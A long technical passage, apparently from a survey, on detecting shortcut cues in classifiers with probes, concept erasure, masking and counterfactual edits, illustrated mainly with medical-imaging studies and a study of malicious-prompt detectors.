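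It helps to design a probe's control around a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control is a second probe, trained after shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position alone can't explain their scores.

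### When the attribute follows the label

Probes for shortcuts face a similar rival explanation. A good classifier encodes its own answer, and if the clinic correlates with the diagnosis, a probe can predict the clinic from the diagnosis alone. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, calculate how far this can take it. For a yes-or-no label and an attribute with two values, the highest AUC is

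½ + |*β*| / 2,

where *β* is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive labels. If 80% of clinic A's lesions are malignant and 20% of clinic B's are, *β* is 0.6, and a probe for the clinic can reach an AUC of 0.80 without any information beyond the diagnosis. A higher AUC shows that the network encodes something more about the clinic. A lower one doesn't rule this out, so He and colleagues recommend scoring the probe separately among patients with the same diagnosis.

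The formula also shows that probing can't help at all when *β* is 1. This was the case in the clinic with the blue lamp, where every malignant lesion came from one room and every benign lesion from elsewhere. A probe for that room could be perfect both on the model that uses the lesion and on the model that uses the tinted corner. Probing within a single diagnosis doesn't help either, because all the lesions came from that room or none did.

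### Checking the attributes on record

Researchers can't train a probe on an unlabelled cue, but they can still use probes to narrow the search. They can check which recorded attributes a model encodes, probe for other recorded data that nobody had thought of as an attribute, or erase all the attributes they know about from the model's internal representations and test whether a probe can still predict the diagnosis.

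If good probes can't identify the scanner from any layer, the model probably doesn't rely on the scanner, so its unexplained accuracy likely has another source. If they can, the scanner remains a possible explanation. A failed probe is weaker evidence if a different method would have found what the probe missed.

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors on the same activations. The detectors included probes, clustering, statistical tests and measures of fairness between groups. They used seven networks on one collection of chest X-rays and four on another. Probes flagged the patient's sex in nine of these eleven cases but never flagged age or race. In every case, however, five to seven of the 13 detectors flagged race. The researchers infer that the networks encode race in a weaker, more spread-out or nonlinear form, and that someone relying on linear probes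 could wrongly conclude that it wasn't there.

The evidence for that inference is weak. Three of the detectors always raised an alarm on artificial data that contained no signal, and only two to four of the other ten flagged race. A fourth detector, which analyses frequencies, also always raised an alarm once the artificial lists of activations reached 512 numbers. One of the X-ray networks, RAD-DINO, produces lists of 768. Without the frequency detector as well, only clustering flagged race for RAD-DINO on the second collection. But false alarms on artificial data may not predict how a detector behaves on real data. A geometric detector that always flagged artificial noise in lists of 256 or more numbers never flagged anything in the X-ray networks.

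Glocker and colleagues trained a new final layer, which is a linear probe, to predict race from the features of chest X-ray networks, and it did far better than chance. The probes in ShortKit-ML may have failed simply because they had too few images (about 2,000 or fewer per collection) or too strict a threshold. The thresholds do hide differences, since within each network exactly the same detectors flagged age and race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to reducing every result to a yes or no.

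The disagreement is still a reason to try more than one kind of probe before ruling out an attribute as a shortcut. On the artificial data, requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree produced no false alarms, but it also missed real differences of 0.2 standard deviations.

### Records that nobody treated as attributes

Datasets often contain more labels than their documentation lists. Every file has a size, a date and a resolution, and usually an identifiable folder or source. Any of these can be used to train a probe without extra labelling. Drenkow and colleagues showed that networks can recover an image's original height after resizing. A probe can show whether a model trained only to diagnose lesions has kept that information.

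These records can also serve as a proxy for an unrecorded cue. Suppose a clinic replaced its lamp in March without recording it. If a probe can separate photographs of the same type of lesion taken before March from those taken later, something about the photographs changed at that time. Someone can then compare the two sets to look for the cause.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well activations reveal the source of a text. The study examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs intended to make a language model misbehave. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could often predict the label by recognising the dataset.

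One set of measurements used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each feature is meant to correspond to one concept that a person can understand. This autoencoder had 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active at a time. A linear classifier using these features identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

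A linear classifier using the original activations at the same layer reached 86.4% accuracy. The autoencoder computes its features from those activations, so the features can't hold more information about the source than the activations do, but they encode it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A linear probe's score therefore depends on how a network arranges information as well as on how much it has.

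To find the features whose value depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained a linear classifier for malicious prompts on all the data, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time. If feature *j* has weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset *i* is missing, its *coefficient retention* is

*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ over all the datasets *i*.

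If a feature has a weight of 2.0 that never falls below 1.9 when any one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.95. If leaving out one dataset cuts the weight to 0.1, the retention is 0.05, and if the weight changes sign, the retention is negative. Fomin treats values below 0.5 as signs of a shortcut, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had such values. The count would fall to 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 28 with 0.7.

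Measuring retention doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If a feature responds to a type of attack that occurs in only one dataset, its weight will drop sharply when that dataset is left out, even though the feature is legitimate evidence of an attack. When Fomin removed all 14 suspicious features, the average AUC on held-out datasets with both kinds of prompt fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin thinks other features compensated and doesn't claim that the 14 caused the classifier's poorer performance on new datasets.

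### Erasing what is known

Another way to search by elimination is to remove the known attributes from the activations and train a new probe to predict the label from what is left. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain other information that predicts the label, which could be real evidence of disease or an unlabelled cue.

LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) is a standard tool for the removal. It relies on the fact that a linear probe's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activations. If the photographs from two clinics have the same average activations, every linear probe gives both clinics the same average score. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can then predict the clinic better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual kinds of training loss. They also prove the converse, so any method that prevents linear probes from beating a constant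 guess must make the averages equal.

LEACE gets there in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. (A direction is a weighted combination of activations.)
2. Remove the direction along which the clinics' averages differ.
3. Undo the rescaling.

In symbols, it replaces the activations *x* with

*x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the overall average, *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ reverses it, and *P* picks out the part linked to the attribute. Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared change.

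The guarantee covers only linear probes, and it is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose that along one direction clinic A's photographs all have values near 0, while half of clinic B's are near −3 and half near +3. Both clinics average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A probe that ignores the sign could still separate them perfectly, and so could the network's later layers, because they aren't linear. Belrose and colleagues address the problem of later layers by applying LEACE at every layer in turn. Researchers can check for remaining traces by training a nonlinear probe for the clinic after the erasure.

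Linear erasure can also remove too much. In the earlier example, 80% of the lesions at one clinic are malignant and 20% at the other. If a network encodes nothing about the clinic except what the diagnosis reveals, the two clinics' average activations still differ by 0.6 times the difference between the malignant and benign averages. Making the clinics' averages equal therefore requires making the malignant and benign averages equal too. LEACE would do this, and a linear probe could no longer read the diagnosis. Someone could wrongly conclude from this result that the network had been relying on the clinic.

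He and colleagues prove a general version. Whenever label and attribute are associated, a linear eraser's output can't satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- The attribute's groups have equal averages overall.
- They have equal averages among examples with the same label.
- The label is still linearly readable.

They also found the conflict in real X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest drain. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the drain among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looked successful across all patients because a probe for the drain did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone.

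Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only among examples with the same label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the performance in detecting collapsed lungs that was lost with LEACE, without leaving much more information about drains. It is also better for testing whether a network's information about the label comes from the known attributes. If a network encodes only the clinic, its averages differ between clinics even among patients with the same diagnosis, and removing that difference makes the diagnosis unreadable. If it encodes only the disease, there is no such difference to remove, so the diagnosis stays readable.

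This test can also correct a mistake in the unexplained accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the model relied only on whether a patient was over 60, and random errors in that record left 16 points unexplained. Such errors shrink the difference between the two recorded age groups' average activations but don't change its direction, so erasing the recorded attribute also removes the true one if the network encodes it linearly. The label would then no longer be readable from the activations, which would show that the 16 points came from age.

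Real attributes are rarely so easy to separate from the task. Fomin tried a blunter method than LEACE on the original activations, removing the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset. A new classifier trained on the remainder was 21.4 points more accurate on a held-out dataset with attacks hidden in emails, but 34.4 points less accurate on another with attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Accuracy over all the datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average.

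The classifier therefore relied on the 16 directions, but they seem to carry information about both the source and the attack. The overall figure of 1.75 points alone would not have shown this, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

### Encoded but not used

A model may not use an attribute even if a probe passes every control and can read that attribute among examples with the same label. A network's final layer typically adds up activations with fixed weights. If it gives a direction in those activations no weight, that direction has no effect on the answer, however clearly a probe can read the attribute from it.

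A network can encode an attribute even when its training does not reward using it. For example, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, trained networks to rate breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. One network was trained on data from Black women only, one on data from White women only, and one on both. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict whether a patient was Black or White.

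| Density network trained on | Accuracy for race | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Black women only | 74.2% | 0.808 |
| White women only | 75.8% | 0.828 |
| Both | 73.2% | 0.792 |

About 58% of the test examinations from these two groups came from Black women, so all three networks encoded race well above chance. The first two were each trained on a single group, so they could not have learned race as a shortcut for density and must have encoded it as a by-product of other features. A network that Khara and colleagues trained to predict race reached 86.7%, so the density networks had also discarded much of the information about race in the images.

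Khara and colleagues argue that if the third network had learned to use race, race should be easier to read from it than from the other two, and it wasn't. This result, along with similar accuracy on density in every racial group, makes them confident that the network doesn't use race. The comparison of probes isn't enough on its own to justify that confidence. All three networks contain features that reveal race, and the third could have learned to give those features more weight in its final layer without making them any easier to read. The similar accuracy across groups is better evidence because it concerns the network's answers. It held even for Asian women, whom none of the networks had seen in training.

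A successful probe is a reasonable warning sign. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical models that encoded demographic attributes more strongly also tended to have larger performance gaps between groups, though the data that led a model to encode an attribute may also have caused the gap. An attribute that a network encodes but doesn't use may also matter later, because a final layer retrained for a new task might use it.

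A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Belrose and colleagues argue that a model can use a concept only if its outputs, and therefore its internal activations, carry information about that concept. If no sufficiently powerful probe can find the concept in those activations, the model can't be using it.

This rule has exceptions when a model combines cues. In the invented hospitals that put their markers on opposite sides, half the patients at each hospital are sick. A model can identify the hospital in an early layer, use it to interpret the marker, and pass on only the diagnosis. Its final layers would then contain no information about the hospital, even though every answer depended on it. Ruling out the hospital as a cue therefore requires probing the early layers too.

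## Testing a suspected cue with controlled edits

Probing can show that a model encodes a cue, but researchers need to edit the cue to show that the model uses it. They can test whether a trained model uses the cue by editing the test inputs and running the same model on them. They can test whether a model of that kind would learn the cue by editing the training data and training a new model.

### A worked example

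Suppose a clinic puts a blue sticker beside every malignant lesion it photographs and a green sticker beside every benign one. A model is trained to classify the photographs, and someone suspects that it relies on the stickers. To test this, they take 1,000 test photographs, half malignant and half benign, make three edited copies of each, and run the model on the originals and the copies.

| Version | Accuracy |
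|---|---|
| Untouched | 99% |
| Stickers removed | 62% |
| Sticker colours swapped between the classes | 8% |
| Sham edit | 98% |

In the sham edit, the software paints over each sticker and draws a new one of the same colour. This disturbs the picture about as much as the other edits do, but the colour still matches the diagnosis. The sham edit lowers accuracy by 1 point. Removing the stickers lowers it by 37 points, so 36 of those come from losing the stickers rather than from the repainting.

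The 62% is harder to interpret. The 12 points above guessing might come from the lesions, from another cue, or from traces of the stickers such as their shadows. The score also depends on how the model classifies images without stickers, which were absent from its training data. If it labels most of them benign, it might get 95% of the benign lesions right but only 29% of the malignant ones, which averages 62%. Separate scores for each class would show this. The AUC also helps, because it stays high if the model still ranks malignant lesions above benign ones and only needs a different cut-off.

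Swapping the colours makes the sticker conflict with the rest of the picture. A model that ignored the stickers would stay at about 98% accuracy, while one that used only the stickers would fall to about 1%, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. The model's accuracy fell to 8%, so it must have changed its answer on at least 91% of the photographs. This is stronger evidence than the removal result, since an edit that merely disrupts a model tends to move its accuracy towards 50% rather than zero.

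### Necessary and sufficient

Removing a cue tests whether it is necessary for the model's accuracy, while keeping only the cue, for example by blanking out everything except the sticker, tests whether it is sufficient. Either edit can be made to the test inputs or the training data, which gives four experiments.

| | Remove the cue | Keep only the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the test inputs | Accuracy that this model has left without the cue | Accuracy that this model gets from the cue alone |
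| Edit the training data and retrain | Accuracy that a new model can reach without the cue | Accuracy that a new model can reach with nothing else |

The experiment at the bottom right is a partial-input baseline. In the one at the bottom left, a new model may reach 99% accuracy on photographs without stickers. This would show that stickers are not needed for high accuracy, but the original model may still depend on them, and the new model may have learned a different shortcut.

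When there is more than one cue, a cue can be necessary for a model's prediction but not sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose every malignant photograph has both a ruler along the edge and a blue tint in one corner, and no benign photograph has either. The table shows how three invented models would score on a balanced test set.

| The model answers "malignant" if it finds | Ruler removed | Only the ruler kept | Ruler and tint removed |
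|---|---|---|---|
| the ruler | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| the ruler or the tint | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| both the ruler and the tint | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that can use either cue stays accurate when the ruler is removed, because the tint is still there. Someone who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the ruler. A model that needs both cues does lose accuracy when the ruler is removed, but it also fails when the ruler is the only cue kept, so someone who ran only the keep-only test would make the same mistake. Running both tests on each cue, and then removing the suspected cues together, distinguishes the three models.

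### Searching by halves

The same edits can help find a cue when nobody knows where it is. An investigator makes two versions of every photograph, one with the right half blanked out and one with the left, and runs the model on both. If accuracy stays high with only the left half visible but collapses with only the right, the investigator splits the left half into top and bottom and repeats the test. Each round halves the area, so six rounds are enough to narrow an image of 64 squares to one.

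In the first round, keeping one half is the same as removing the other. After that the two tests differ, because keeping one quarter of the image is not the same as removing a different quarter. It is worth doing both, since the search can go wrong in several ways:

- If there are copies of the cue on both sides, each half works alone. The search can follow one copy to its location, but someone then has to remove that copy and search again.
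- If the model combines information from both sides, neither half works alone. This would happen if a tag in one corner identified the hospital and a marker in another gave the diagnosis in that hospital's code.
- If the cue is in a different place in each photograph, no fixed half contains it. The search then has to run on each photograph separately.
- If the model also uses the lesion, the search may end at the lesion and miss a weaker cue elsewhere.

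Small visible fragments are also unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Keeping a random area of the same size visible instead is a useful control. Retraining the model at each step avoids the problem, but it takes much more compute and tests whether a new model could learn from the fragment, rather than whether the original model relies on it. The method fails when the cue is spread across the whole image, because either half is then enough for the model, as is any quarter, and the search can't narrow the cue to one location.

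### Adding diseases to chest X-rays

An edit can also add a cue. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that redraws a chest X-ray to match a written request, such as adding a lung mass, while preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. They used it to test models that look for several diseases at once. Sick patients often have more than one disease, so a model might treat a visible sign of one as evidence for all the others.

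They took X-rays with no abnormal findings, added one finding to each, and measured how the models' predictions for the other findings changed. In every model they tested, adding a single finding could change the predictions for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for hernia. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points, measured by their rank among all the model's predictions.

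The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the edits. A resident and an experienced radiologist each assessed 400 edited X-rays. They judged 93% of them realistic, and for six of the eight findings they saw the requested abnormality in 89% to 99% of cases. They saw emphysema in only 76% of the cases where it was requested and lung nodules in 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped both findings from the later tests.

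The bigger problem is that the tool often added findings that weren't requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images where the tool was asked to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in these images would often be right. Cooke and colleagues consider the combination with fluid medically reasonable, since heart failure is a common cause of fluid in the lungs. But the enlarged heart is still a second change to the image, so the experiment can't show that the fluid alone caused the model's response. The changes in the hernia predictions are harder to explain by unrequested findings, because the ones that readers often saw were enlarged hearts and fluid.

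The reported changes are measured between an original X-ray and a redrawn one, so they include any effect of the redrawing itself. As a control, a sham edit would redraw the X-ray with a request that adds nothing.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied removal and keep-only edits to both training and test images. They made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection: the full image, two with the lungs blacked out, and two with everything except the lungs blacked out. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them, because an outline still reveals the lungs' shape. They trained models on each version and tested every model on all five.

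When training and test images had the same masking, the models did well whichever part of the image was hidden. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, including when a rectangle covered the lungs. For pneumonia, it was never below 0.74. A baseline that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia. The area outside the lungs therefore contains information about the diagnosis beyond those three attributes.

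Some of the models' accuracy on X-rays with the lungs masked may be legitimate, because fluid around the lungs can extend past the edge of a mask and the outline mask leaves the heart visible. To check how much a person could still diagnose, Sourget and colleagues showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident. Of 35 conditions present in the images without lungs, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. This makes it less likely that the models were using ordinary medical evidence, though models can find real signals that people miss.

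The test-time edits help show what the models trained on full images use. For all five conditions, these models did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs. When the X-rays showed only the area inside the precise outline of the lungs, the models scored near or below chance on three conditions. Models trained on lungs alone did much better on the same images, so those images did contain usable evidence of the conditions.

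The full-image models could have scored poorly on isolated lungs simply because a pair of lungs on a black background looks nothing like their training data, so the low scores don't establish that the models ignore the lungs. None of the five versions controls for this with a sham edit, which would black out an equally large area elsewhere in the image. The good performance without lungs is easier to interpret, since an unfamiliar image would not raise a score. It shows that these models can use information outside the lungs, but not how much they also use the lungs themselves.

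### Glaucoma

Sourget and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where the task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors check for it by looking at the optic disc, especially how much of the disc is taken up by a central hollow called the cup.

| Visible in training and test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
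| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

The models score highest with only the disc and close to chance without it, so these results show no sign of a shortcut.

But a model can use the right part of an image and still rely on the wrong property of it. Disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma, so the researchers enlarged the masks in the photographs of only one class, either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma. For the models trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested and stayed there, so the size of the visible area had a very strong effect on their answers.

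This doesn't mean that disc size explains the original AUC of 0.78. Enlarging the mask for one class adds a new cue that separates the classes perfectly, so any model that responds consistently to it can reach 1.0. The larger opening also shows some retina around the disc, which these models had not seen in training. Measuring how much disc size contributes would require resizing the discs in both classes so that size no longer predicts the label, then checking how far the AUC falls from 0.78.

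The experiment does show why masking didn't reveal the shortcut. The same pixels show both the cup and the size of the disc, so hiding or revealing the whole region can't separate their effects.

### Editing inside the network

Researchers can also leave the image alone and edit the model's activations. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of images with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's location from the cue-free run and inserted them into the other run. If *s* is the model's score for its original answer, the share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

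(*s*₍with cue₎ − *s*₍after insertion₎) / (*s*₍with cue₎ − *s*₍without cue₎).

For example, if the score is 5 with the cue, 1 without it and 1.4 after the insertion, the insertion has undone 90% of the cue's effect.

The insertion worked well in early layers, but typically stopped working well about 57% to 66% of the way through the network. From that point, it undid at most a fifth of the effect for at least three layers in a row. By then the information had spread to other locations, so someone who edited only a late layer could conclude that the model ignores a cue it depends on.

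Wang and Lu checked that this pattern was specific to the cue. Neither sham edits, which replaced the background with another of the same type, nor insertions at random locations reproduced it. Inserting activations over a wider area delayed the method's failure but did not prevent it.

### Changing how well the cue predicts the label

Editing the training data makes it possible to vary a cue's strength as well as remove it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a faint texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind had its own texture, and a photograph received the matching one with probability *p*. Otherwise it received the texture of another class. With *K* equally common classes, the texture then carries

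log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ ((1 − *p*) / (*K* − 1)) bits

about the label. With ten classes this ranges from 0 bits at *p* = 0.10, where the texture matches only by chance, to 3.32 bits at *p* = 1.

They trained a simple classifier on the features of seven image representations, most of them from pretrained networks, and tested it on four kinds of image. The table gives averages over the seven. In the "conflict" images, the texture belongs to a different class from the object, as when the sticker colours are swapped. The last column gives the share of answers that follow the texture when the object is nearly invisible.

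| *p* | Bits | Accuracy, same mix as in training | Accuracy, conflict | Accuracy, texture removed | Answers following the texture, object suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 66.1% | 23.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

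The first row is a control, in which the texture is present but doesn't indicate the label. Removing the texture raises accuracy by 8 points, presumably because the object is then easier to see.

The other rows show why it helps to combine retraining with test-time edits. At *p* = 0.75, removing the texture lowers the classifier's accuracy by 28.6 points to 62.7%, so it clearly uses the texture. But that is almost as high as the 65.9% of the classifier whose training texture was useless, so it had learned to recognise the objects nearly as well and used the texture in addition. At *p* = 1, accuracy without the texture is only 35.6%, so that classifier had largely learned the texture instead of the object. In the sticker example, a new model trained on photographs without stickers would provide the same comparison. If it reached 85%, compared with the original model's 62%, the original model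 had failed to use other evidence that could have raised its accuracy by 23 points.

Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks at *p* = 0.10, and these followed the texture in only 6.8% of conflict images. When training continued on data in which the texture was highly predictive, the figure rose to 82.7% after one pass through the data and 100% after 48. A model that has learned without a cue can therefore quickly learn to use it if later training data contain it.

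*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images. The real photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while the generated images were PNG files, which do not. The real and generated images also differed in size. A detector could use either property to separate the two groups without learning anything about how the images were made. The paper showed that detectors learned from both. When the researchers removed these differences from the data and retrained the detectors, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 points for two common types of network. This is good evidence that the cues had shaped what the detectors learned, and the test didn't depend on anyone seeing a difference in the images.

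### A detectable cue that seemed to go unused

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which the data contain a cue that the trained model apparently ignored. Xin audits GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. During training, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. To create each question, a language model read a real text with a passage missing and wrote several plausible but wrong replacements. The correct option is therefore always the original text and the wrong ones are all machine-written, so a model could learn to pick the option that differs from the rest.

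Xin first tested whether a classifier could distinguish the two kinds of option using only five simple statistics, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. None of the five measured meaning. The classifier's AUC was 0.562 over 315,499 options, with 0.584 for mathematics, 0.583 for science and 0.416 for computer code.

The AUC for code is 0.416, which is odd because it is below chance. Xin looked at ten code questions and found that every wrong option differed from the right one by a single small change, such as "<" in place of ">". That would make the options hard to tell apart, but the AUC should then be about 0.5. Perhaps options from the same question ended up in both the training and test data. If the correct option is in the test data, all its near-copies in the training data are labelled wrong, which would lead a flexible classifier to classify it as wrong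 too. A simpler classifier, less able to memorise, scored 0.503.

Xin then trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. One learned from the original questions. The other learned from a control version in which another language model had rewritten every option, right and wrong, so that all of them were machine-written. (For code, it changed only names and formatting, since free rewriting might have repaired the errors.) Both copies then answered 900 new questions in three versions:

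| Trained on | Original options | All options rewritten | One original wrong option put back | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Control data | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The *exploitation gap* is the accuracy with all options rewritten minus the accuracy with one original wrong option put back. Xin expected a model that relied on the source of the text to choose that option more often and so have a larger gap. The model trained on the original data had a slightly smaller gap, and the paper concludes that the model did not exploit the cue within this training budget.

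The evidence for that is very weak. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, and the models scored between 0.19 and 0.30. When a model can barely answer the questions, its scores are little evidence of which method it tends to use. Some scores are too far below 0.25 to be chance, so something other than guessing is involved, perhaps answers in the wrong format. Each model also trained for only 60 steps of 8 examples, so it saw at most 480 of the 3,000 training questions.

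The difference between the two gaps is about five questions out of 900. If the four accuracies behind it varied independently, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points. The real margin may be narrower because both models answered the same questions, but it should also include variation between training runs, and Xin trained each model only once. In science, the one subject where both models were clearly above chance on the original questions, the gap was larger for the model trained on the original data (0.063 against 0.050), but that difference is just as uncertain.

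The edit also has a problem, because the option that Xin puts back is one of the original wrong answers, which a language model wrote. A learned preference for human text would not lead a model to choose that option. A model that had learned to recognise the style of the wrong answers would avoid it and score higher, which would shrink the gap. A more direct test would swap the cue, using human-written text for the wrong options and machine-written text for the right one.

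The rewriting also probably affected more than style, because it lowered accuracy by about 7 points for both models, including the one trained on rewritten options. Xin acknowledges the small budget and the single run, and claims only that the result counts against a shortcut that is easy to learn. These accuracies don't support even that claim. The finding that the cue is faint is better supported, and a model would gain little from using a faint cue.

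### Checking the edits

A faulty edit can create an effect or hide one, so researchers need to check the edited examples before looking at the model's answers. Wang and Lu give the most detailed procedure. When their images came in separate layers, they required pixels outside the edited area to change by an average of no more than one brightness level out of 255. The main object also had to be nearly unchanged, as measured by a separate image network. They then inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and type of edit, looking for damage to the object, visible remains of the cue, new objects and obvious seams. If more than 5% failed, they revised the editing method and started again.

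They also kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score for the model's original answer by a set amount. This filter suits their study of how a cue's effect travels through a network, but it would bias an ordinary test of how often a model uses a cue, which has to include the pairs in which removing it had no effect. They measure the score as well as the answer, which is reasonable because a cue can contribute a lot without determining the answer.

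The effect of an edit can also depend on what replaces the cue. In pictures of land birds and waterbirds, Wang and Lu "removed" water backgrounds by inserting land backgrounds, and vice versa. With only two kinds of background, this is closer to a swap than a removal, so it should have a larger effect. They also used randomly chosen backgrounds and a plain background in the average colour of the training images. A plain background contains no misleading cue, but it looks less natural. If all three replacements give similar results, the choice probably doesn't matter much.

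Average accuracy can hide the effects of removing a cue. In Wang and Lu's bird experiments, editing out the background lowered average accuracy only from 96.8% to 94.1%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0% on images where the background had matched the bird, but rose from 75.8% to 85.7% in the group where the model had done worst.

### Edits to exam questions

The main risk in editing text is changing the right answer or making the question harder for everyone. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk in multiple-choice questions about medical images. Models answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with all the information, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% from the answer options alone. One suspected cue was length, because the correct option was sometimes longer and more specific than the others.

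The researchers had a language model make small edits to the questions to remove each suspected cue. They kept an edit only if the question still tested the same medical point and had the same single best answer.

| Cue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest or most specific | 306 | −6.58 |
| Only the correct option specifies a place, direction or range | 101 | −4.77 |
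| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.50 |

Accuracy could drop just because the edited questions were harder, so Wang and colleagues checked which options the models chose instead. After the length edits, the models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. General confusion would have spread the errors more evenly. But the edited options may also have become more convincing, because adding detail to a wrong answer changes more than its length.

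Removing one cue can introduce another. Some edits meant to remove the cue about place and direction made a wrong option the longest. When the researchers excluded those cases, the models still favoured the edited options over the untouched ones by 2.70 points, but only 39 questions remained.

Experts reviewed a sample of 150 edited questions and found 142 medically valid. If the sample is representative, about 5% of the edits were faulty. The effects in the table are about that size, and a faulty edit could lower accuracy by making the answer key wrong. Recomputing the effects on validated questions only would help check for this.

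Some cues can't be edited safely. A chest tube in an X-ray may reveal the diagnosis, but it may also be what the question is about. Removing it could make the image no longer fit the question, or the patient's condition no longer make sense. Wang and colleagues confirmed nine cases in which a device or other treatment material revealed the answer, and found 48 borderline ones. They treat confirmed cases that they cannot repair as candidates for exclusion. This protects the benchmark, but the edits then don't test how models handle those cues.

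The resulting set of 1,000 questions shows that selection can go too far. Without the image, models got only 5.2% of them right, whereas guessing gets 20% in one of the three datasets the questions came from. Such a low score suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text misleads models, as well as questions that need the image. The researchers describe the set as having fewer shortcuts rather than being free of them.

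### When a correction creates a new shortcut

As with the knee X-rays, mitigating one shortcut can lead a model to rely more on another, a problem described in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Wang and Lu use that paper's dataset of cars, in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. After a correction for the background, a removal test on the background alone would look like a success even if the model now relied more on the object. Testing every cue again after each correction would catch this.

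In RoentMod, the correction itself introduced a new cue. When Cooke and colleagues added edited X-rays to the training data, the new model relied much less on one disease as a sign of another. Its AUC for hernia rose from 0.82 to 0.92 on held-out X-rays from the same collection and from 0.78 to 0.90 on PadChest. But every edited X-ray had only one added finding. The model learned this pattern too, and tended to underestimate the chance of a second disease when one was visible.

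## Cues that are spread through the whole input

A *diffuse cue* is present in many parts of the input, so removing any one part changes little. Someone who blanks out regions one at a time may find that no single region matters and wrongly conclude that there is no cue.

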